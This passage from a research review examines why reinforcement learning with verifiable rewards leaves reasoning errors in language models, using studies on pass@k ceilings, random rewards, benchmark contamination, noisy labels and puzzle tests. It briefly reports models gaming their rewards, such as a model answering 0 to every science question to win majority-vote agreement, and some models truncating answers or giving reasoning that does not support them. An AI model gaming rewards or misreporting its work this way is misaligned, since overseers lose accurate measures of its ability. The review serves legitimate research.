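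A low rate of wrong answers does not guarantee a high net score. Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer on 4% of the questions it failed to get right, the lowest rate on the new version, but it is not among the top three by net score. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On an earlier version, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A small model can achieve that by declining to answer almost every question it can't answer correctly, which may be most of the test.

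## What the model brings from pretraining

Rewards act only on the responses that a policy samples, and at the start of training those are mostly responses that pretraining made likely. Reasoning errors may therefore come from limits in the base model rather than from poor feedback. If reinforcement learning mostly selects among solutions that the base model could already write, errors will persist on problems where the base model can't produce a good solution. Even a perfect verifier wouldn't fix those errors, and developers would need better pretraining or worked solutions from a stronger model.

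### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known support for this explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models that other groups had trained with RLVR to their base models, letting both attempt the same problems many times. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and all but one were versions of Qwen2.5. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

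An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average chance of solving a problem at least once rises from 21% to 45% with one attempt, but falls from 96% to 50% with 128 attempts.

This can happen even when every verdict is correct. A solution that the model has a 2% chance of writing on each attempt appears in only 15% of groups of eight attempts, so training rarely reinforces it, and updates from other problems can make it rarer. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base models were to write the trained models' solutions, and concluded that those solutions were already within the base models' range. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend that range.

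However, Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms by the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256, and found a large gap for all six. Many of the trained model's first-attempt errors are therefore on problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts, so a lack of correct answers in the base model cannot explain them. Training must have failed to select the correct answers, perhaps because a single verdict on a long response is too coarse, or because the algorithm used it poorly.

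### What repeated sampling can and cannot show

Pass@k counts right answers, and with enough attempts some will be right by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and wrote at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and wrote at least one valid solution to 23. On AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case, the base model had valid solutions to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six.

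Most of the base models' rare successes were probably genuine, although the AIME numbers are tiny. The team found the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by luck. However, in Wen and colleagues' study, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME when only correct answers with valid reasoning counted.

Whether a solution counts as "already in" the base model depends on how many attempts are allowed. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes each step 95% reliable, the success rate rises to about 60%. Measured by pass@1024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, the gain is rather small, since the base model already scored 63%. But a person who asks once is about 600 times as likely to get a right answer. The base model's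 rare success is also of little use to anyone who can't tell it from the thousand failures.

A model that fails a problem many times may still be able to solve it. If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The measured ceiling therefore depends on how many attempts the researchers make.

### Attempts to get past the ceiling

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, argues that most training runs stop too early. Ordinary training penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting model, and over a long run this penalty limits its improvement. The team periodically replaced the starting model in the penalty with a recent copy of the policy, and kept training on many kinds of tasks. They report that the trained model beat its base model across a wide range of pass@k tests, including on some tasks that the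 base model failed no matter how many attempts it got. The run combined longer training with more varied tasks, so either could be responsible for the gains.

Accurate rewards may also matter. When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answer keys, its pass@k was 4.6 to 16.6 points higher than that of the base model and the other models they compared. When they used wrong keys, its score with several attempts fell below the base model's. In this experiment, the quality of the feedback determined whether training widened or narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. This is hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining fixes the limit of that range.

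Rahman and colleagues make a similar reply, but their numbers are less convincing. They observe that training on eight problems raised both pass@1 and pass@16 in most of their tests, so it did more than close the gap between the two. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on pass@1 and only 2.6 on pass@16, so closing the gap accounts for nearly all of its improvement. Llama-3.2-3B fits their claim better, with gains of 10.8 and 18.8 points. But the base models in the Tsinghua study usually needed more than sixteen attempts to overtake their RL-trained versions.

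In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of mistakes the rewards removed. They trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics and compared 64 solutions to each problem from before and after training. They tried several sampling temperatures, which control how random the solutions are, and used the best one for each model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved most, by 45 percentage points, on training problems it had already solved about 40% of the time. On the test set, it solved no problem that it had not solved before training.

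The researchers then separated planning from execution. GPT-4.1-mini summarized the steps of the reference solution and checked whether each of the model's solutions included them. When a solution included the steps, it also checked whether the model had carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model usually had the right plan. Execution was the main problem, and reinforcement learning improved it most. Elementary mistakes in arithmetic and logic became less common, while mistakes about high-school mathematics did not decline meaningfully. On one problem, the model's chance of success had depended heavily on whether it happened to write "unit" or "block", a choice that made no difference to the mathematics.

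Qin and colleagues built a toy version of the problem to find out when training can get past the ceiling. Each question gives a starting state and an encoded list of actions. The model has to decode the actions and then apply each one using a table learned in pretraining. Decoding stands for planning, and applying the actions stands for execution. The pretraining data also contained a misleading hint that usually appeared with a particular action, but the hint was useless in the later training and test questions. After pretraining, the model answered about 40% of new questions correctly.

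Reinforcement learning made the toy model more reliable but helped it solve few questions that it couldn't solve before, as with real mathematics. It helped the model solve more of these questions when the researchers removed the misleading hints or reduced the number of possible actions. It also helped with many more when they used four times as many training questions.

That last result partly supports the feedback explanation, because the pretrained model stayed the same while more questions came with accurate rewards. But the toy model never solved every question. The researchers also caution that its small set of states makes new solutions easier to find by chance than in real mathematics.

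### Problems the base model never solves

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied problems beyond the ceiling. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and repeated this with three random seeds. Ordinary GRPO would learn almost nothing from the hardest problems, because even a problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts produces a success in only 3% of groups of eight attempts.

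The team picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten unsolved problems that seemed closest to its reach. A teacher model wrote solutions to these twenty problems, and the team trained the original model to imitate them. The team then ran ordinary GRPO on a larger set of problems near the model's limit, measured the limit again, and repeated the whole process twice.

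The experiments used five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. This suggests that the ceiling is easy to raise once the model gets a few solutions from an outside source.

This supports the rival explanation more than the feedback explanation, because a worked solution gives the policy something it could not sample itself, and a reward only scores the policy's own output. Two of the three test sets, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, are also old enough that some models may have seen them in pretraining, which would make solutions easier to recover.

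### Learning from random rewards

If a model already has most of the ability it needs from pretraining, almost any reward might bring it out. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards improved its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true ones. Random rewards have a J of zero, so under the theory of noisy verifiers the model should have learned nothing. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

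Gupta and Joshi describe three explanations for this result, and they consider the question open.

One explanation is clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how far an update may move the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, training stops lowering the probability of a token that started at 90% once it falls below 72%. The upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops training from raising it. A token that started at 1% can reach both limits, 0.8% and 1.2%. Common tokens therefore tend to become more common even when the rewards are random. Training would amplify the model's existing habits, which for Qwen2.5-Math include reasoning in the style of computer code, and this could help it reach right answers.

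Clipping has no effect if the developer uses each batch of responses for only one update, because the policy hasn't changed since it generated them. Rahman and colleagues trained their models this way, so clipping is unlikely to explain the gains from weak feedback in their study.

Another explanation is that the model is strong. Researchers who favor this explanation calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and they report gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family.

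The remaining explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first part of a problem and asking them to continue it. In one example, the prompt ended after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and the rest of the question was about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

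The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of the question. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it did so for 2%. Qwen2.5-Math was almost certainly trained on much of MATH-500, which weakens every result that relies on this model and benchmark.

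It is less certain that memory explains the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the base model scored much worse when they used the official chat format, which it had not seen in pretraining. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without that format. Some of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from practice with the format rather than recall of the answers.

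For a clean test, the team generated new arithmetic expressions, some with answers such as 6490.42220471333, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond its estimated ceiling before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model's ability. The researchers conclude that these results rule out the model's strength as an explanation. But evaluating a long expression is very different from solving a competition problem, and a model could have habits that help with only one of them. New competition problems would have made a closer comparison.

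"Random" also covers very different kinds of feedback. Zhu and Kang replaced each answer key with a random whole number, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower after training than the base model. A coin flip for each response gives right and wrong answers the same chance of a reward, but with a random key nearly every response gets zero, and the rare reward almost always goes to a wrong answer that happens to match. In a group of sixteen responses, a single match gets an advantage of +3.87, so training strongly reinforces it.

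### Weak feedback on different models

The random-reward result makes it important to test weak feedback on more than one model and subject. Rahman and colleagues tested it with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science, and the graph and grid puzzles mentioned earlier. They weakened the feedback by using very few problems, wrong answer labels, or a reward generated by the policy itself instead of an answer key.

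How well models learned from few problems depended on both the model and the subject. Qwen models did about as well on unseen mathematics problems after training on 8 problems as after training on 2,048, while Llama models needed at least 512 to improve meaningfully. But the amount of data also mattered for Qwen models when they trained on the puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text.

Comparing two Qwen models gives cleaner evidence about pretraining than comparing Qwen with Llama, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-1.5B but had additional pretraining on about a trillion tokens of mathematics. When each model trained on eight mathematics problems, the math model's training reward kept rising until step 302, while the general model's rose until step 170. The math model also gained more on a set of hard science questions (10.5 points against 7.0), although neither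 model had trained on science in that run.

Some of this apparent transfer may have little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.0 points on MATH-500 after training on the puzzles, and the researchers treat this gain as reasoning skill that carried over. In the other study, the same model gained almost exactly as much on MATH-500 after training with random rewards. The two studies used different setups, so the match could be a coincidence, but a control run with random rewards would have shown how much of the gain came from the puzzles.

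Self-generated rewards worked only for the models with extra mathematical pretraining, and only in the form of majority voting. Rewarding the policy's own confidence eventually made every model worse. Majority voting failed when Qwen2.5-3B trained on science. The policy learned to answer 0 regardless of the question, which earned full reward because its answers all agreed. It could still do the reasoning. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel, after deriving the right formula.

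### How the researchers measured learning and faithfulness

Rahman and colleagues wanted a way to tell which models would learn from weak feedback. They define the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of the highest value it attains in the run:

$$t_{\text{sat}}=\min\{t:\bar r_t\ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\}.$$

Most improvement on unseen problems came before this point, and models that reached it later usually improved more. The researchers suggest watching for saturation as a sign that more training won't help. A developer can calculate the exact step only after the run, because the formula uses the run's maximum, but a long plateau is easy to spot.

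The researchers first considered whether models saturate early because they try too few approaches. GPT-4o grouped 16 responses to each problem by strategy, and the researchers calculated a diversity score from the group sizes. Llama scored higher than Qwen on mathematics even though it learned less, so they concluded that diversity alone does not indicate how much a model will learn.

Their formula makes this conclusion weaker than it sounds. If the K groups contain shares p₁ to p_K of the responses, the score is

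$$\frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

A model that splits sixteen responses evenly between two strategies gets a score of 1, and so does a model that uses a different strategy for each of the sixteen. The score therefore measures how evenly a model uses its strategies, but is a poor measure of how many it has.

Llama and Qwen did differ on mathematics in faithfulness, or whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. OpenAI's o3 scored each response 1 if the reasoning led coherently to the answer, 0.5 if it had serious gaps, and 0 if it did not support the answer. Among correct answers, a much smaller share of Llama's than Qwen's scored 1.

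A faithful response can still be wrong. The response that counted 9 as a prime and reached 77 would probably be rated fully faithful, because its reasoning leads to its answer. The measure mainly detects answers that the reasoning does not support, and it detects only some invalid steps.

Whether faithfulness predicts learning is also less certain than the paper suggests. Nearly all the models were highly faithful on science, and Qwen and Llama were about equally faithful on the puzzles. To separate the models in all three subjects, Rahman and colleagues had to combine faithfulness with diversity, counting diversity only among faithful responses. With so few models, a combined measure could fit the results by chance. The researchers checked o3's labels against two other judges and found fairly good agreement (0.75 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But they used only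 16 responses from a Qwen model for this check, and the main finding depends on judging Llama correctly.

### Preparing Llama to learn

The strongest part of the study is the Llama intervention. Rahman and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and gave one copy extra pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned copies of both models on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, training some to write long reasoning traces before the solution and others to write only the solution. Finally, they trained all the copies using reinforcement learning with the same weak feedback. The table shows how much each improved on unseen problems, with Meta's instruction-tuned version for comparison.

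| Preparation | Eight training problems | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | none | none | none |
| Solutions only | none | none | none |
| Reasoning traces | modest | modest | none |
| Extra mathematics, then solutions only | none | none | modest |
| Extra mathematics, then reasoning traces | largest | largest | largest |

The extra pretraining helped much more when the model also learned from reasoning traces, and traces alone were not enough when most labels were wrong. The feedback was equally weak within each column, so the differences must come from how the model was prepared. This is good evidence against the strong claim that little besides better rewards would reduce errors.

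The traces made the models more faithful, as the researchers had predicted. The models may also have learned other useful habits from the traces, such as checking results or trying a second approach, so the experiment does not show that faithfulness caused the improvement.

The prepared models still received some good feedback, but at an earlier stage of training. The researchers kept only traces that ended in a correct answer, so 43,500 answers had already been checked before the model learned from its eight problems. A useful follow-up would be to fine-tune another copy on unchecked traces to test how much the filter contributed.

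### How much wrong labels cost

Rahman and colleagues report that Qwen models tolerate up to 70% wrong labels on mathematics and science, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Both teams used a model's own wrong answers as labels, so the source of the wrong labels doesn't explain the disagreement.

The two papers differ partly because they use different points of comparison. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that the Qwen models still improved on their starting scores, while Zhu and Kang emphasize the loss compared with clean training. A model that gains 30 points from clean rewards could lose 5 of them and still look robust, but the same loss would halve the benefit for a model that gains only 10.

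The two studies may also have differed in how many of their labels were actually wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked theirs, while Rahman and colleagues sampled 96 responses to each problem and used the most common answer that an automatic checker rejected. If the checker rejected a correct answer because of its format, that answer could easily be the most common one. If 16.4% of these supposedly wrong labels were correct, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, a dataset described as having 70% wrong labels would really have about 59%.

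Neither point explains why Llama did so much worse than Qwen with the same kind of wrong labels. Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly on wrong labels as on correct ones, so it seems to have learned whatever answers it was given. How much feedback quality matters therefore depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math can gain a lot from a reward that carries little or no information, so experiments on it will tend to make poor feedback look harmless. If a model can't solve any of the problems, even good feedback will look useless.

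Nobody knows how far these results apply to the strongest current models. Most of the models tested have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest have 32 billion. The developers of the leading commercial models generally keep their base models private, so outside researchers can't check which solutions those models could already produce before reinforcement learning.

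## Errors that remain when the reward is exact

Arithmetic and puzzles are the easiest domains in which to make feedback exact and see which errors remain. A program can generate unlimited new problems and check every answer, so errors that persist after long training on these problems must have a cause other than the feedback, unless the feedback was too coarse to learn from.

Many well-known studies, however, only test finished models on puzzles, and outsiders don't know whether the developers rewarded those models for solving similar ones. A failure then shows a limit of the model tested, but training with exact rewards might have removed that limit.

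The length of training also matters. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with planted checker errors, even the policy trained with the clean checker still failed some of its arithmetic problems, but more training might have removed some of those failures.

### Two puzzles with a perfect checker

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) come fairly close to the ideal test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two puzzles that a program can solve perfectly. In the scheduling puzzle, the model sees a list of activities with start and end times and has to choose as many as possible without overlap. In the subsequence puzzle, it has to delete as few numbers as possible from a list so that the rest increase from left to right. From 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it should keep 335, 452 and 606. Each instance had exactly one best solution, and the model had to report both the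 solution and its size.

The researchers compared three rewards: one for getting the size right, one for getting the whole solution right, and one that gave partial credit for each correct item before the first mistake. The table shows how often the most common of 256 responses was right on test puzzles.

| Puzzle | Reward | Right size | Right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | none (before training) | 24% | 0.4% |
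| Scheduling | size only | 68% | 34% |
| Scheduling | whole solution | 74% | 72% |
| Scheduling | partial credit | 75% | 71% |
| Subsequence | size only | 58% | 8% |
| Subsequence | whole solution | 63% | 42% |
| Subsequence | partial credit | 70% | 40% |

The size-only reward was accurate, but it checked only a small whole number that a model can often guess. On the subsequence puzzle, the policy stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only an answer. Rewarding the whole solution raised the share of correct solutions from 8% to 42%, so poor feedback had caused many of the earlier errors.

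Flaws in the reward did not obviously cause all of the model's errors. In Alam and Rastogi's experiments, a model trained with an exact reward for the whole solution still got 28% of the schedules and 58% of the subsequences wrong. Partial credit gave more detailed feedback but did not produce more correct solutions. However, the training ran for only 120 updates on roughly 1,500 puzzles of each type, and the test puzzles differed in length from the training puzzles. The remaining errors could come from too little training or from a failure to generalize to new lengths.

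The schedules also contained invalid steps. The standard method is to sort the activities by end time, then take each one that doesn't overlap with those already chosen. The trained models often began with a list that looked sorted, but even with the better rewards, it was in exactly the right order only about 2% of the time. When the researchers instead used an exact reward for correct sorting alone, the model gave the sorted list as its final answer and solved almost nothing. After 30 updates with this reward, switching back to the size reward no longer helped, even on the training puzzles.

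Alam and Rastogi also argue that training taught the language model shortcuts for the subsequence puzzle, because a statistical model could predict the language model's answers well from simple features of the list. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of those features come from patience sorting, a standard way to compute the right answer. The answers of a model that solved every puzzle would therefore also be highly predictable from the features.

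### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication is another task with unlimited correct examples. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied why models have such difficulty multiplying two four-digit numbers without written working. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on 80,800 examples.

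Take 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. The last digit depends on a single product, 1 × 5. The thousands digit depends on four products (8 × 5, 3 × 1, 3 × 0 and 1 × 5), which add up to 48. It also depends on a carry of 1 from the hundreds column, which depends on the columns to its right. The total is 49, so the model should write 9 and carry 4. In general, counting digits from the right and starting at zero,

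$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor \hat c_k/10\rfloor ,$$

where a and b are the digits of the two numbers, c is a digit of the answer, r is a carry (zero at the start), and ĉ is the running total. The middle digits need information from all over both numbers, which researchers call a long-range dependency.

With standard training on multiplication questions and answers, a two-layer model got about 81% of individual digits right but at most about 1% of whole products. A twelve-layer model did no better. Both quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and the two-layer model then learned the hundreds digit. Neither learned the four digits in between. Training kept adjusting the model to correct those digits, but the error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question at a time, measured the effect on each digit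 of the answer, and found that the failing model did not use some of the digits it needed. Training had settled on a poor solution that small changes could not improve.

Two changes to training solved the problem. The first started with examples that showed the working, then removed a little more of it in each round until only the question and answer were left. The resulting two-layer model multiplied with 100% accuracy. Its first layer stored the products of pairs of digits, and its second layer retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. The Transformer architecture therefore does not make the failure inevitable, even in a small model.

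In the second change, the examples contained no working. The researchers attached a small predictor to the network and trained it to output the running total for each digit (49 in the example) while the network learned to write the answer. Accuracy rose to 99%.

The running totals made the right solution easier for training to find, but they added no facts that the data lacked, because they follow from the question. Even without them, the standard training data gave the correct value of every digit, which is much more than a right-or-wrong verdict provides. Someone who blames feedback for reasoning errors could still claim this result as support, because the running totals provide correct information about intermediate steps, and Bai and colleagues themselves compare the removal of written working to process supervision.

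They also worked on values inside the network, whereas a verifier checks only what a model writes. If the model writes just the product, the verifier has no running totals to check. It would also accept only about one response in a hundred from the model with standard training. The fix is therefore closer to a change in the learning problem than to a better reward. It is only indirect evidence against the idea that accurate feedback on answers is enough, because these models learned by imitation, not reinforcement.

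Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and argues that multiplication has no inherent long-range dependency. He wrote the products of all pairs of binary digits on a two-dimensional grid, which turns long multiplication into a series of steps in which each cell depends only on its immediate neighbors. A network with 321 parameters that repeats one local rule learned these steps from numbers of two to six bits, then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers in the test without a mistake.

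Zichao Wei gave Transformers and other networks the same grid and the same training. These networks also learned to predict a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero on longer numbers because they could not repeat the step reliably. The comparison changes only the model and keeps the feedback fixed. It is weaker evidence about language models, since the Transformers had only a few thousand parameters and the grid did part of the multiplication in advance.

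Outside such experiments, a model can write out its working or use a calculator. Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models solve these multiplications but may rely on tools.

### Small mistakes over many steps

A model can also know how to do every step and still fail a long task. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability

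$$p^t .$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%. If p is the accuracy per step, a model can complete ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half of the time, which is 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

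An exact reward for finishing a long task may still help little. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would complete 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts, so there would be almost no successes to reward. Rewards on shorter tasks could reduce the error rate first. In related work, Qin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly improved how reliably models carried out their plans. More random sampling made their small Qwen models much less accurate on easy problems before training on checked answers, but hardly affected accuracy afterward.

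Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this kind of reliability directly. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

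All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15 when it had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula does not predict. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They checked whether the model added the next number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a flawless history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. These models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and making the models larger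 did not eliminate it.

They attribute these errors to pretraining, because a model that has learned to predict likely text tends to follow a series of wrong answers with another. If they are right, better labels for the single step would not fix the problem, because these models already do that step almost perfectly when the earlier answers are correct.

Earlier mistakes did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3 versions that had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Perhaps the rewards trained them to try to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. But the setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and they worked out each new turn without referring to their previous mistakes. Removing earlier history also helped models without this training, so the experiment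 doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

Reasoning also helped models perform many additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few steps without it, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, managed over 100. The table shows the longest sum that each of four commercial models completed at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the per-step accuracy this would require if errors were independent.

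| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

A model can split a long sum into parts, so these figures may not apply to tasks where each step depends on the last. Sinha and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show which part of training made GPT-5 so much more reliable.

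### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its replies

The best-known argument for a fundamental limit comes from Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, who also tested finished models. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they gave four kinds of puzzles to models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

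Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles reached a certain size, around eight or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt did not help. The Apple researchers suggest that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which makes the collapse seem less mysterious. The values in the table come from the formula for independent errors.

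| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes one mistake in a hundred moves would solve most five-disk puzzles and almost no eight-disk ones, without any sudden loss of ability. But a constant error rate does not explain everything, because it would put the first mistake at about the same move on average, whatever the number of disks. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve.

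Solution length was also a poor predictor of difficulty across puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed around the fourth move of a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of the larger river puzzles, which would make pretraining part of the explanation.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus largely wrote, attributes the failures to the test. He points out that six or more pairs of people can't cross the river under the rules with a boat for three, but the Apple team counted every such attempt as a failure. This is a serious mistake, although it can't explain why Claude failed with three pairs and a boat for two, because that puzzle has a solution.

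Lawsen's other objection is that the models deliberately cut their answers short. Most failed before nine disks, although a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 at about ten tokens per move. He cites an answer in which the model wrote that it would leave out the remaining moves to keep the answer short. If training taught models to avoid long answers, the rewards would be partly at fault, but neither paper tested this.

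When he instead asked models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they were highly accurate in a small number of trials. This shows that they could produce the algorithm, perhaps because it appears in many textbooks, but not that they could carry out 32,767 moves. The Apple team's experiment with the algorithm in the prompt also suggests that having the algorithm isn't enough for the Tower of Hanoi, since the instructions left only the moves to carry out. For a puzzle with checkers, however, the supplied algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to do much of the solving itself.

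Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the model for a few moves at a time and gave it the resulting position, so it didn't have to write long answers. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without reaching the goal.

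When the team used only river puzzles that have a solution, Gemini solved them for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves solve the puzzle. The original river results are therefore weak evidence of how long a chain of reasoning a model can sustain, but the Tower of Hanoi failures were at least partly real.

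None of these studies rewarded a model for solving the puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes training small models on correct solutions to the same four kinds of puzzle. The best model solved 97% of the validation puzzles that involved rearranging stacks of blocks, but only one of nine Tower of Hanoi puzzles, the one with a single disk. There was far too little data to call this a limit, and the models, T5 and GPT-2, are much weaker than current ones.

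*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports training models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks. The ability of Mamba, a non-Transformer model, to then solve larger puzzles depended heavily on the random starting point of training. Pythia, a Transformer, never solved the larger puzzles. The Mamba runs used the same training examples, so the quality of the feedback can't explain the large differences between them.

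### Clean training, messy tests

Exact rewards may also fail to prepare a model for problems that look different from its training problems. In *Large Language Models Reasoning Abilities Under Non-Ideal Conditions After RL-Fine-Tuning*, Tian, Blaschko and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three language models and one model that also reads images, then tested them in three non-ideal settings. In the first, they put unrelated text before the question, such as a weather report before a problem about buying beer. In the second, they added distracting details to the question without changing its meaning. In the third, the model had to examine each possible answer as if it were correct before choosing one.

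Training improved the models on ordinary problems, but their performance fell significantly in all three settings. Showing them a worked example of how to ignore distractions, or rewarding them for considering every option, left much of the weakness in place.

It is too early to blame the architecture, because the models were trained on clean questions and tested on noisy ones. By this report's standard, the feedback was accurate but had poor coverage, and rewarding correct answers to noisy questions might fix the problem. A fall in performance after reinforcement learning also does not show that reinforcement learning caused it. That would require evidence that the same models coped better with the distractions before training.

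### How quickly the limits have moved

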